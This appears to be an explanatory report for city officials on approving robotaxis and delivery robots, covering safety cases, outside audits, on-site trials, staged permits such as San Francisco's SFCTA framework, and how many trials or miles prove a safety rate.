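| High-severity events | Performance in situations that could injure people badly, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each bug |
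| Risk management | Whether staff resolve every risk above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring of cars in service catches new dangers |

At Waymo, each criterion has an owner, who writes a report on the new release. A committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation based on the reports, and a Safety Board makes the decision. Waymo sets its targets before each review, which makes it harder to relax them after seeing the results. No criterion automatically outranks the others, and the final judgement is qualitative, although single events have blocked releases.

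The board also decides how to release the new version. It can exclude driving in dense fog, install the software on a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide the miles among cities. A city with heavier rain might get fewer miles at first. Local officials could ask how many miles the board has allowed in their city and why. That single number would show them how confident the company is about their streets.

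Everyone who signs off on a release works for Waymo, and outsiders can't tell how strict the process is because Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets. A fire chief can learn that Waymo counts stranded cars, but not how many it tolerates. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. The industry may need common measures, but a company can still publish its own limits in the meantime.

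### Who could check

Someone outside the company therefore needs to review the case. Choosing a reviewer involves a trade-off between expertise and independence, because the people who know the technology best often depend on the company for money or information.

| Reviewer | Competence | Independence | Cost to the city | Access to confidential material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City or site staff | They know the streets but rarely the software | Good, unless the site earns money from the service | Staff time | Limited, since companies fear public disclosure |
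| State regulator | It can hire specialists | Good, though open to political pressure | None directly | Good if the law requires disclosure |
| Auditor paid by the company | Usually high | Weaker, since the company picks the auditor and the scope | None | Very good, but the public may see only a press release |
| Reviewer shared by several cities | High if enough cities join | Good | A share of the fee | Depends on what the companies agree to |

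Companies have announced several outside reviews since the start of 2025, and most have been narrower than the headlines suggest. Waymo (2025) reported that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. For the safety case, the auditors read Waymo's policies, interviewed its staff, and compared its processes with an industry consortium's best practice and with ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance arguments. For remote assistance, they also spent several days watching the staff at work.

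An auditor can confirm that a company follows good procedures without judging whether its cars are safe enough for a particular city. Waymo doesn't claim in its announcement that TÜV SÜD reran its tests or checked its collision predictions. An approving body that wants those checks would have to ask for them separately.

Such announcements need careful reading. In April 2025 the driverless truck company Gatik said it had received "independent validation" of its safety case from TÜV SÜD (Automated Warehouse, *Gatik autonomous trucks get safety validation from TUV SUD*). Gatik (2025) then issued a corrected release whose headline refers only to an "independent assessment" of its approaches, although its chief executive still calls the work an "independently-validated audit". According to Autonomous Vehicle International, TÜV SÜD used its own framework to assess Gatik's methods.

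Two other TÜV SÜD reviews cover safety management, which is how a company makes and oversees its safety decisions. In March 2026, TÜV SÜD issued a formal recommendation under the relevant European regulation for the system Mobileye uses for its Level 4 vehicles, according to S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system*. It will also assess how the truck company Einride evaluates updates to its technology, according to CCJ's *Einride taps TÜV SÜD to validate autonomous EV truck safety processes*. The Einride review is relevant to any city whose robots receive new software every few weeks.

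Torc, another truck company, says it wants a wider review, in which a third party judges its framework, its arguments and the quality of the evidence for each claim. Torc (2025) named a firm called Edge Case for its independent assessments and said the collaboration would produce a better-structured safety case. That's useful to Torc, but a reviewer that helps improve a safety case may later be judging the results of its own advice.

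None of these reviews concerned a sidewalk robot. A city that wants such a review could have the company pay for it, but choose the auditor, set the scope and insist on reading the full report. This would remove much of the conflict of interest at no cost to the city. ARC, the scheme for care-home robots, likewise has an independent body certify each robot.

Sharing a reviewer would also make reviews more affordable. If a thorough review of one company cost $120,000, that would be $4,000 for each of the 30 robots a company may run in Glendale. Split among twenty such cities, the cost would fall to $200 per robot, the same as Los Angeles charges a company with 50 robots. The shared reviewer would examine the software and the remote staff, and each city would check only its own traffic speeds and footway widths.

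Companies will worry about their secrets, especially when outsiders review their safety case. California regulators told companies that contracts would bind such experts to confidentiality, according to Covington. New York lets applicants ask the city to keep trade secrets out of public records. A shared reviewer could work under similar terms and publish a short report listing what it examined, what it didn't, and which of its objections the company hasn't resolved. The unresolved objections matter most, and a company is unlikely to publish them voluntarily.

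A state regulator with specialist staff is probably the best reviewer for robotaxis, since it can compel disclosure. Many states barely review delivery robots, so a reviewer shared among cities looks more promising for those. Enough cities would have to take part, because a company could otherwise avoid the review by starting in cities that don't ask for one.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

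Critics often say that a team whose job is to show that a robot is safe will look for evidence of safety rather than hazards. The team may stop once the argument looks complete, without finding the missing hazard at the crosswalk. Critics also say that the document becomes a goal in itself. A company could write something true under each of California's 14 headings and still run a dangerous service.

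Waymo responds by dividing the work among different people. Certified safety experts who didn't develop or run its release process write the safety case. The owners of each method check that the writers have described it correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues say this also helps the company find defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim even though the evidence for it is sound. For the robot at the crosswalk, one defeater would be that its sensors were tested only in daylight.

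This is better than letting engineers assess their own work, but it only partly answers the criticism, because all of these people work for the same company, which wants to launch. Outside reviewers are also limited, because systematic ways of evaluating safety cases "remain underdeveloped", according to *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026). The paper proposes comparing a company's argument with cases that other experts have already reviewed, then assessing the quality of the evidence. The comparison should catch forgotten hazards, provided the earlier cases dealt with similar machines.

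The better defence of safety cases is that the usual alternative gives a reviewer even less to check. New York's certification is a single sentence, with no reasoning in which to find a mistake. A written safety case commits the company to particular assumptions. If the company writes that drivers on a street keep to 30 mph, a resident with a radar gun can prove it wrong, and after a crash an investigator can ask why nobody measured their speed.

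An approving body could counter the bias directly by paying someone to look for flaws in the safety case. That person might spend two days walking the routes with a wheelchair user and a street engineer to find hazards the company left out, which even a small city could afford.

### Questions for the company

A council member or hospital manager doesn't need an engineering degree to test a safety case. These questions should expose most of the weaknesses described above:

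- Which version of the machine and its software does the case cover, and which changes would make you revise it?
- Which of your assumptions depend on our streets or corridors, and who has checked them here?
- Which harms does your main claim leave out? Does it cover a blocked kerb ramp or a delayed ambulance?
- What result would have made you postpone the launch, and did you choose that limit before you saw the figures?
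- Which tests did the machine fail in the past year, and what did you change afterwards?
- What happens if it loses contact with your remote staff halfway across a road?
- Who outside the company has reviewed the case, who paid them, and did they examine your evidence or only your procedures?
- May we read their full report, including the objections you haven't resolved?
- How many machines or miles has your own safety board allowed here, and why not more?

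Some companies will decline to answer a few of these questions, citing confidentiality, sometimes with good reason. A reasonable compromise would be for the company to offer to show the material to a reviewer under contract. Asking for the answers in writing and attaching them to the permit also helps, because a false answer then breaches the permit's conditions.

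## Testing the system's behaviour at the site before opening

A safety case and a good record in other cities mostly describe a robot's average behaviour, which can hide a high failure rate at one location. Suppose a company's robots have crossed streets 100,000 times and got stuck 100 times, or once in every 1,000 crossings. If 50 of those failures happened at an awkward junction that the robots crossed only 500 times, they got stuck there once in every ten crossings. A city with a similar junction needs to know the rate for that junction, which the company may never have calculated.

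Behaviour also changes with the crowd. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, describe following delivery robots on foot through two districts of Seoul, for a week in each. In the city centre, people walked fast, often while talking on the phone, and frequently nearly collided with the knee-high robots. On the outskirts, people strolled, and some stopped to watch. Different companies ran the two fleets, which may explain part of the contrast. But robots also kept stopping and honking during the lunch hour and moved smoothly at quieter times, which the difference in companies can't explain.

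### From a list of situations to a decision

The approving body should first list the situations that the machine will meet at this site. Some can come from past incidents elsewhere, such as the robot that waited in a kerb ramp in Pittsburgh and the one that drove under police tape in Hollywood. Others come from walking the route. Cheon and Shin watched from the robots' height, about 29 inches, and noticed that tactile paving and drainage grates affected how the machines moved. A robot that struggles on tactile paving may get in the way of blind people who rely on it. The list will still omit situations that its writers have never seen or imagined.

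Simulation comes next because it can send thousands of virtual cars through a red light without endangering anyone. It is weaker at predicting how people and robots move around each other. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) used a pedestrian simulator that had no established settings for such robots. The study took settings from earlier research, gave the robot the width of an adult man and compared 81 combinations to see how much the robot's manoeuvring varied. A company should also report results from a range of combinations, because a city can't tell from just one whether the results depend on a lucky choice of settings.

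On a closed course, testers can cut a robot's power halfway across a mock street or push a dummy into its path, but the dummy may not resemble the people on the real street. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations of three robots in Germany between 2023 and 2025, in increasingly realistic settings. Two were cleaning machines, for a park and a pedestrian underpass, and the third helped visitors in a library. The team's safety experts had to adapt industrial test procedures, which assume healthy adults of working age who know the risks of their workplace. One standard for driverless industrial trucks represents people with two cylinders, one standing and one lying down, neither of which resembles a toddler crouching to look at a delivery robot.

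The company then maps the real routes and can test its software in a silent run, in which a person steers the machine while the software records what it would have done. This can reveal poor mobile reception or a misread kerb at little risk. But because the software doesn't control the machine, the test can't show how people would react to its choices. Liang and colleagues note that robots in public sometimes stop abruptly and startle people into evasive movements. A silent run could record that the software would have stopped, but not these reactions. The map also becomes outdated once a crew closes a path.

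In supervised operation, the robot drives itself on the real routes while an attendant stays close enough to stop it. The trial should cover the conditions that the permit will allow. The Seoul Facilities Corporation, a public operator, plans to test semi-autonomous snow-clearing robots in winter weather before it decides where to use them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul to push AI robots out in the cold with snow-clearing project*. Heavy snow interferes with sensors, so a September trial would leave out the main difficulty.

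The site should also be set up during testing as it will be after opening. Incheon airport plans to test self-driving cargo tugs with drivers aboard in 2027 and aims to run them without drivers in designated areas in the second half of 2028. Seoul Robotics cannot modify the airport's infrastructure during the tests and must rely on sensors on the vehicles, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul Robotics takes decade of autonomous driving expertise to Incheon airport* (2026). This makes the trial harder for the company, but the result won't depend on special equipment that someone might later remove.

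Attendants can hide a fault by correcting it early. If an attendant moves a robot off a kerb ramp before anybody needs the ramp, the log will show a successful delivery. Each intervention should therefore count as a failure unless a reviewer watches the video and finds it was unnecessary. Attendants may also change how passers-by behave, since people are probably less likely to tease or obstruct a robot with a member of staff beside it.

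Finally, someone who doesn't earn money from the service decides whether it can open, using limits that the approving body set before the trials. The approval can be partial. For example, a robot that fails at one crossing could still operate on routes that avoid it. The decision covers only the version tested, so a major software change may require another test.

### The behaviours to test

The trials below would suit a delivery robot, and most need only small changes for a robotaxi or hospital robot. The numbers are examples.

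| Behaviour | Trial at the site | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding | Someone looking at a phone walks towards the robot on the narrowest stretch | The person has to step aside, or the robot honks to clear its way |
| Leaving kerb ramps clear | A wheelchair user approaches from the road while the robot waits to cross | Any part of the robot is on the ramp or in the space behind it |
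| Meeting wheelchair and cane users | They approach from in front, from behind and around a corner | The robot touches them or leaves less room than the permit requires |
| Failing safely on a crossing | Staff cut the motor halfway across, with the road closed to traffic | The robot is still in the road after two minutes |
| Emergency scenes | Firefighters lay a hose across the footway and put up tape | The robot enters the scene or ignores an order to leave |
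| Work zones | A crew closes part of the footway without warning the company | The robot passes the barrier or detours into traffic |
| Dark signals | The city switches off the signals at a crossing | The robot sets off in front of a car or waits where it blocks the ramp |
| Loss of network | Staff disconnect the robot at several points on the route | It stops in a place where people cannot get past |
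| Several robots meeting | Four robots converge on a narrow stretch | They block the footway for more than 30 seconds |

A test of yielding has to record whether the person or the robot gave way. Cheon and Shin found that people consistently gave way and that the robots rarely did. The robots sounded a car horn or played a polite recorded request to pass, but only when a person was in the way, never for a dog, a box or another robot. All of these robots could have passed a trial that counted only collisions. Cheon and Shin describe their findings as partial, and the robots worked only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., so the study doesn't show how they would behave in the evening or at weekends.

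Research on robots controlled by AI models has run into a similar scoring problem. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of safety tests, describes SAFE-SMART, a benchmark that checks a machine's whole path against written safety rules. It finds failures that a record of task success or failure alone would miss. A delivery robot can likewise deliver every meal on time but block a ramp on the way.

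The trials with wheelchair users should involve people who live nearby and know the route. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, who felt they would have to compete with robots for sidewalk space. The team also interviewed eight robotics practitioners, who said problems often arose because companies dealt with accessibility only after something had gone wrong. Both groups wanted companies to consider accessibility from the start. The researchers then paired disabled people with practitioners in four design workshops.

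The interviewees compared two ways for a robot to meet a pedestrian: steering around the person at a safe distance or stopping completely. Neither is always better, since a stopped robot is easy to pass on a wide footway but gets in the way on a ramp. The interviews and workshops took place over video calls, so the participants were judging pictures and videos. The study is good evidence that robot companies should involve disabled people early, but it doesn't show whether a particular power wheelchair will fit past a particular robot. A city could find that out in an afternoon of testing at the kerb, and it should pay the people who help.

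Some failures appear only when many machines are operating at once. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, as the rules require, but they also sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests overwhelmed the staff, and Waymo later disclosed nearly 1,600 stoppages, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

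A city can test for this without stalling real robots on its streets. The company could send its remote staff 30 simulated requests at once. If three people are on duty and each request takes two minutes, the last robots will wait 18 minutes before anyone looks at their problem. The test should be run when the fewest remote staff are on duty, because a power cut could happen then too.

### South Korea's certificate and the draft ISO standard

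South Korea tests outdoor robots nationally. Since November 2023, robots with an operational safety certificate have legally counted as pedestrians, so they may use sidewalks but must not jaywalk or cross on red. Their operators must also have insurance, according to *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks*. Certified robots may weigh up to 500 kg, about 11 times the limit in Los Angeles, and travel at up to 15 km/h (9 mph). They may be at most 80 cm wide, and their speed limit depends on their weight, according to *The utilization of outdoor mobile robots for delivery, patrol, and other new* (2023).

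A robot normally has to pass all 16 test items, although a company can skip the crosswalk tests and accept a narrower permission. The Asia Business Daily's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots* lists speed control, emergency stops, obstacle detection, crossing at crosswalks, staying within the operating zone and control devices among the items. Other accounts add stability, security and remote operation. None of these items specifically concerns kerb ramps, wheelchair users or emergency scenes, though some of the items not named in these accounts might.

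The most useful feature for other countries is that the permission can match what the robot has demonstrated. In June 2026 Hyundai obtained a certificate for its MobED Pro, a wheeled robot that weighs up to 132.5 kg. Shin (2026), in *HyundaiMotor's Robot Hits the Streets*, reported that the company had applied without taking the crosswalk tests, so the robot may not use crosswalks. Its remote control works only over a short range, so the operator has to keep the robot in sight. The certificate also sets a lower speed for slopes. A council could copy this by excluding from a company's permit every situation that the company declines to test.

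Regulators treat new kinds of machine separately. In October 2026, South Korean regulators gave four-legged patrol robots in Cheonan a special exemption with extra conditions, while wheeled delivery robots use the ordinary certificate, according to Qazinform's *South Korea to use four-legged patrol robots to guard public spaces*. This is sensible because a legged robot can climb stairs but might fall on someone.

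A national certificate doesn't settle every question about how a robot will perform at a particular site. ROBOTIS's certified GAEMI robot crossed a street without traffic lights by stopping, checking for cars and setting off when none was coming. It carried a flag because drivers might not notice such a low machine, according to ROBOTIS's *avoiding obstacles and slowing down with ai eyes*. Whether drivers see the flag depends partly on parked vans and the evening sun, which differ from street to street.

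Companies can also prepare for the examination through a programme announced in May 2026, which offers preliminary performance checks and pays 80% of the certification fee, according to Newspim's *대구시, 실외이동로봇 안전인증 문턱 낮춘다* (2026). This help is valuable to small companies, but a robot prepared for a known test may do worse in an unfamiliar situation, so a city should keep some of its own trials secret until the day of testing.

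The international standard ISO 4448, a series on mobile robots in public areas, may eventually give cities a common set of tests. ISO (2024) has published an overview as a technical report, which sets no requirements. Part 2, on how the robots should operate, began as a working draft in October 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/WD TR 4448-2*. Part 3, on anticipating risks further along the route, is also under development. Part 7, on how robots behave on human pathways, is the closest to a site test, but it was only a proposal in 2024.

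Moe and Andrews report that the ISO 4448 drafts would have robots stand aside for people and keep a "shy distance" from them. The series has no direct legal force in the United States, but a city could already adopt the idea in a permit and choose its own distance in inches. If a company claims its robot follows ISO 4448, the city should ask which part it means and whether that part is finished.

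### Robots that run on general AI models

A list of street situations is less adequate for a humanoid in a shop or care home, because people can ask it to do almost anything. Its AI model has to recognise that a request is dangerous, and researchers can test the model's judgement before anyone puts it in a robot. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, did this with a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind. The benchmark has three parts:

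- 319 written scenes based on real injury reports from hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has his grandmother's pill in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury, judge how severe it could be and say whether a proposed action would help.
- 287 short videos made with AI. The model has to recognise the danger and name the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury.
- 164 AI-generated images, each with a rule about the robot's body, such as the heaviest load it can lift. The model points to the objects that it may handle, and a single point on a forbidden object counts as a violation.

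The three strongest models at the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, recognised the type of injury in 92.3% of the written scenes on average. They judged actions less accurately, with a top score of 74%. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 also recognised risks much less reliably in video than in text, with gaps of 27% and 40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the last safe moment by an average of 0.75 seconds, in which a robot moving at 5 mph travels five and a half feet. In the image test, models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

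No robot moved in the experiment, and many of the mistakes concerned which objects a particular gripper could hold, so these rates do not mean that a robot would hurt someone in 38.6% of its tasks. A real robot may also have separate limits on its force and speed that work even when the model is wrong. But a perfect score would not show that the robot's cameras are clean or its brakes work. Smaller, faster models generally did worse than large ones, which matters because robots often need a model that can respond quickly on board.

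The weakness looks at least partly fixable. After extra training that included only 200 examples, a Google robotics model broke the rules less often than any of the other models. But the team made those examples the same way as the test images, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to a real kitchen.

The models in the study are now more than a year old. Eide and Holt report that Google released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 with a newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, but they still base their case on the violation rates from 2025. Those rates are a poor guide to current models, which may do much better. A hospital considering such a robot should ask for results from the exact model the robot uses, tested with rules written for its arms and grippers, and then run its own trials in the corridors.

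### How many successful trials are enough

Suppose a robot waits at a kerb ramp in repeated trials and never blocks it. The number of trials a city needs depends on how often it could tolerate a failure. If the robot's true chance of success in each trial is *p* and the trials are independent, its chance of succeeding in all *n* trials is *p*^*n*.

A robot that succeeds only 95% of the time can still pass every trial in a short test by luck. To keep the chance of that below 5%, the city needs enough trials, *n*, that 0.95^*n* is less than 0.05. This gives *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, which is 58.4, so 59 trials are enough. A worse robot would be even less likely to pass them all, so if all 59 succeed, the city can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 95%. The same calculation for a 99% success rate gives 299 trials.

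The 95% confidence means that a robot below the required standard would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that this robot has a 95% chance of meeting the standard.

| Success rate to support | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed | Chance that a robot with a true rate of 99.9% passes with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 97% |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 94% |
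| 99% | 299 | 473 | 74% |

If robots wait at a ramp 100 times a day, a 95% success rate would allow them to block it five times a day. The city might reasonably ask for 299 trials there, which would take about ten hours at two minutes each. A fire crew won't lay its hose across the footway that many times for a test. Five successful runs of a mock emergency are still worth having, but by the same formula they support a success rate of only 55%.

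The calculation also assumes that the company cannot keep retaking the test until it passes by chance. A robot with a true success rate of 95% has about a 5% chance of passing a 59-trial test, but a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The city should record every attempt, including any that the company calls practice. After a failure, the company should have to explain what it changed before it restarts the test from the first trial. A longer test that allows one failure is less likely to reject a good robot, but the city has to choose this rule before the first trial.

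Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a city runs 60 trials over six days, ten a day. If light and weather decided every result, so that all ten trials each day had the same outcome, the city would in effect have only six trials, which support a success rate of 61%. The rate that the 60 trials support is probably between 61% and 95%. Spreading the trials over more days, hours and ramps adds more information than repeating the easiest trial. The city can draw the times and places at random from everything the permit would allow, so that neither side chooses favourable conditions.

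Staged trials also miss much of what people do when they aren't taking part in a test. A wheelchair user who has come to test a robot already knows it is there. In Seoul, Cheon and Shin saw pedestrians open the lids of robots parked outside restaurants, which a test team might not think to try. Rare faults are even harder to catch. A fault that causes trouble once in every 10,000 crossings has only about a 3% chance of appearing in 299 trials, so it will probably first appear when the robots are in service.

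## Permits that widen in stages, and what the mileage proves

A fault that the site tests miss will first appear in service, so a city has good reason to keep the first fleet small. A staged permit does this by starting narrow and widening only when the company meets stated performance conditions. The most detailed example here is the *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). SFCTA has no power to license robotaxis. It wrote the framework to illustrate what state and federal regulators could do, and its staff have since pressed legislators and regulators for permits of this kind.

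The framework is still a proposal. SFCTA tested it on synthetic data for an imaginary company called Omicron, because California's regulators collected too little data to test it on a real one and companies redact much of what they report.

### San Francisco's five stages

| | Testing with a driver | Driverless pilot | Commercial 1 | Commercial 2 | Commercial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars per 250,000 residents | 100 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
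| Hours | Any | Evening | Evening | Midday and evening | Any |
| Area | Almost anywhere | Mainly quiet residential | Mainly quiet residential | Outside the urban core | Almost anywhere |
| Top speed | 65 mph | 25 mph | 25 mph | 35 mph | 65 mph |
| Freeways | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Weather | Any | Fair, with at most light rain or fog | As in the pilot | As in the pilot | Any |
| Public passengers | No | Free rides | Paying | Paying | Paying |

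In a city of 850,000 people, roughly San Francisco's size, a company could run 170 cars in the pilot and 3,400 in the last stage. SFCTA starts with evenings partly because traffic is heaviest from 7 to 9 a.m. and from 3 to 6 p.m. A car that stalls in the evening delays fewer people, but evening driving may not be safer per mile, since Waymo notes on its safety data page that crash rates are generally higher late at night.

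To move to the next stage, a company must drive a minimum distance and keep eight kinds of event below set rates. Three are injuries, deaths and collisions that damage property. The other five are meant as early warnings and include disengagements, when the software stops driving or the test driver takes over, and occasions when a car obstructs firefighters or other first responders. The table gives the highest rate per 100 million miles at which a company may enter each stage.

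| | Driverless pilot | Commercial 1 | Commercial 2 | Commercial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum miles so far, driverless unless stated | 2 million (safety driver aboard) | 1 million | 2 million | 5 million |
| Property-damage collisions | 132 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| Injuries | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Deaths | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| First responders obstructed | 7,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Disengagements | 500,000 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
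| Unplanned stops over 2 minutes | 500,000 | 167,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| Unplanned stops over 15 minutes | 50,000 | 17,000 | 2,500 | 1,300 |
| Vehicle retrievals | 7,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 200 |

The first three limits stay the same throughout because SFCTA thinks robotaxis should never do worse than human drivers. These limits are placeholders taken from national averages. The limits on stops and obstructions tighten as the fleet grows. A company may enter the pilot with one two-minute stop every 200 miles, but must reduce that to one every 8,000 miles before the last stage.

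The regulator can put a company that exceeds a limit on provisional status, which lets it keep operating but requires it to report a falling rate every quarter. The regulator can also send the company back to an earlier stage or revoke its permit. These steps are not automatic, unlike suspensions under ARC, the scheme for care-home robots. The regulator considers how serious the event was and whether a reasonable human driver could have prevented it, and should document its reasons. This discretion makes it easier to be lenient with a popular company. But when a company has had only one or two collisions, the video of each is probably more informative than the rate.

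### Omicron's progress

Omicron starts testing with safety drivers in January 2022. Over 22 months, its cars cover 2.6 million miles without a collision and disengage 1,501 times, or about once every 1,700 miles.

The driverless pilot begins in October 2023 with 170 cars, and one of them has a collision in November. The pilot covers only 308,638 miles by the end of the quarter, so one collision is a rate of 324 per 100 million miles, far above the limit of 132. SFCTA writes that this raised Omicron's "injury rate" and, in a caption, calls it the first injury, but the results table lists one property-damage collision and no injuries. The mix-up would matter in a real permit, because an injury would count against the lower limit of 75.

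Omicron goes onto provisional status. Its collision rate then falls because it keeps driving without a second collision, and it drops below the limit in May 2024. A company with one collision gets below the limit after about 758,000 miles. By October Omicron has driven 1.3 million driverless miles and enters the first commercial stage, with up to 340 cars. It leaves that stage after one quarter. SFCTA credits it with over two million driverless miles in that quarter, but the total includes the pilot, and the new stage adds only about 745,000. Omicron also has its first injury in those miles.

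Omicron takes longer to get through the second commercial stage. It exceeds both collision limits for part of 2025 and then gets back within them, but its cars still make too many stops of over two minutes. It doesn't advance until April 2027, up to 18 months later than it could have with fewer stops.

This exercise shows that a regulator could run the scheme with a few standard reports, but it can't show that the limits would prevent injuries, because SFCTA chose the simulation's event rates.

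### How many miles it takes to prove a rate

The statistics resemble those for the 299 trials at a kerb ramp, with miles in place of trials. Suppose a fleet injures people at a true average rate of *λ* per mile, and every mile carries the same small risk whatever happened before it. Over *m* miles, the expected number of injuries is *μ* = *λm*. The Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, gives the probability of exactly *k* injuries:

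P(*k*) = e^(−*μ*) × *μ*^*k* / *k*!

For no injuries, this probability is e^(−*μ*). To show with 95% confidence that its injury rate is below a limit *λ*, a company with no injuries needs enough miles that a fleet exactly at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of having none. Setting e^(−*λm*) to 0.05 gives *m* = −ln(0.05)/*λ*, or about 3/*λ*. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses the same formula for fatal accidents. Solving for the rate instead gives the rule of three, which says that after *m* miles without an event, the company can claim with 95% confidence a rate below 3/*m*.

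SFCTA's injury limit allows one injury per 1.33 million miles, so proving that a system meets it takes about 4 million miles without an injury. Proving that it meets the limit for deaths takes about 225 million miles without a death. *Certified Control* (2021) gives an older figure of 275 million miles, which corresponds to a death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles.

A company needs more miles if its vehicles have injured or killed anyone. One injury raises the requirement from 4 million miles to 6.3 million, and one death raises it from 225 million to 357 million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates the extra miles under a different method, which also counts prior confidence in the engineering. Even a good fleet will eventually injure someone, so a company whose injury rate is half the permitted limit would need about 26 million miles to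 have an 80% chance of proving it is below that limit.

### What the early stages can do

SFCTA lets a company start charging fares after one million driverless miles, a quarter of the distance needed to prove that it meets the injury limit. One injury in a million miles is a rate of 100 per 100 million miles, so a company meets the limit at one million miles only if it has had no injuries. It can have had one injury by two million miles and three by five million. The table shows how often companies of different quality would meet the limit when they first reach each distance.

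| True injury rate | At 1 million miles | At 2 million miles | At 5 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the limit | 69% | 83% | 88% |
| Exactly at the limit | 47% | 56% | 48% |
| Twice the limit | 22% | 20% | 6% |
| Five times the limit | 2% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |

At one million miles, more than a fifth of companies twice as dangerous as SFCTA allows would pass, and nearly a third of those twice as safe as it requires would fail. Omicron's provisional status is also weak evidence, because it is based on only 308,638 miles. A company exactly at the property-damage limit would average 0.41 collisions over that distance and have a 33% chance of at least one, so Omicron may have been no worse than the limit and had bad luck.

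Omicron still hasn't proved much when it enters the last stage. It has had 10 injuries in 19.5 million driverless miles, or 51 per 100 million miles, but its true rate could be as high as 87 at the same level of confidence. By the end of 2032, it has driven 220 million driverless miles without a death and needs about five million more to prove that it meets the limit on deaths too.

The calculation also assumes that all miles are alike. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) warns that a company can accumulate miles on empty roads that hardly challenge its software. SFCTA's pilot comes close to requiring such miles, because it restricts the cars to quiet areas and a maximum of 25 mph. These limits protect the public, but a million miles without incident under them would provide little evidence of how the cars would perform in midday downtown traffic.

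SFCTA's expert panel distinguished managing risk, which means limiting how much danger the public is exposed to, from proving safety, which means demonstrating the outcome with statistical rigour. The framework is mainly for managing risk. The early stages can't do anything else, because proving safety takes the miles of a large fleet, which the city hasn't yet allowed. For example, a company that injures people at five times the limit would injure about four people in a million pilot miles. If it started at Omicron's final pace of roughly four million miles a month, it would injure 15 people every month.

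The rates of frequent events are much easier to estimate early. Omicron had 63 stops of over two minutes in its first driverless quarter, which puts its true rate between about 16,000 and 26,000 per 100 million miles. The limit for the next stage is 167,000, so Omicron clearly passes. A regulator could reasonably rely on stops, obstructions and retrievals in the first year, and investigate each injury. SFCTA suggests that these early warnings may also predict later harm. This seems plausible, but SFCTA offers no data showing that companies with fewer stops injure fewer people.

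ARC's 400 supervised hours have the same weakness as SFCTA's first million miles. ARC allows one intervention in that time, but even 400 hours with none would show only that the robot's rate is below one per 134 hours, which is three times the limit. Showing that the robot meets the limit would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention. A robot that injured someone once every 1,000 hours on average would have a 67% chance of finishing its 400 hours without injuring anyone.

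### California's 50,000 miles

The rules that California's DMV adopted in April 2026 also work in phases. A company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial service. The requirement for heavy vehicles is 500,000 miles in each phase, and 200,000 of the total must be in California, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. SFCTA's *Comments on DMV Draft AV Regs* (2024) describes an earlier draft that left the mileage blank so that the department could settle it with stakeholders. The final mileage requirements may therefore be based more on negotiation than on statistics.

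Omicron's pilot fleet would cover 50,000 miles in 15 days. If it injured nobody, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its injury rate at about 6,000 per 100 million miles, which is 80 times SFCTA's limit. A fleet with an injury rate ten times that limit would have a 69% chance of completing the pilot without an injury.

The 50,000 miles make more sense as a minimum amount of practice. The department also reviews the company's safety case, and it can limit a fleet's size, area, speed or weather when public safety requires it. The department has most of the tools in SFCTA's framework but has published no numbers for when to use them. SFCTA's *Comments to CA DMV Draft AV Regulations* (2025) objected that the draft set neither a measure of risk nor a standard for when risk becomes unreasonable. Inside Global Tech notes that the final rules don't define "unreasonable risk" either, so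 companies can't know in advance what record would lead the department to halve their fleets.

### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

A human benchmark is the rate at which human drivers cause the same kind of harm in comparable conditions. Comparing a robotaxi company with that benchmark requires the company's mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough of it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, released the most thorough outside comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. The researchers started with the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. They removed duplicates and incidents that happened off public roads, involved a human driving or weren't really crashes, which left 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024.

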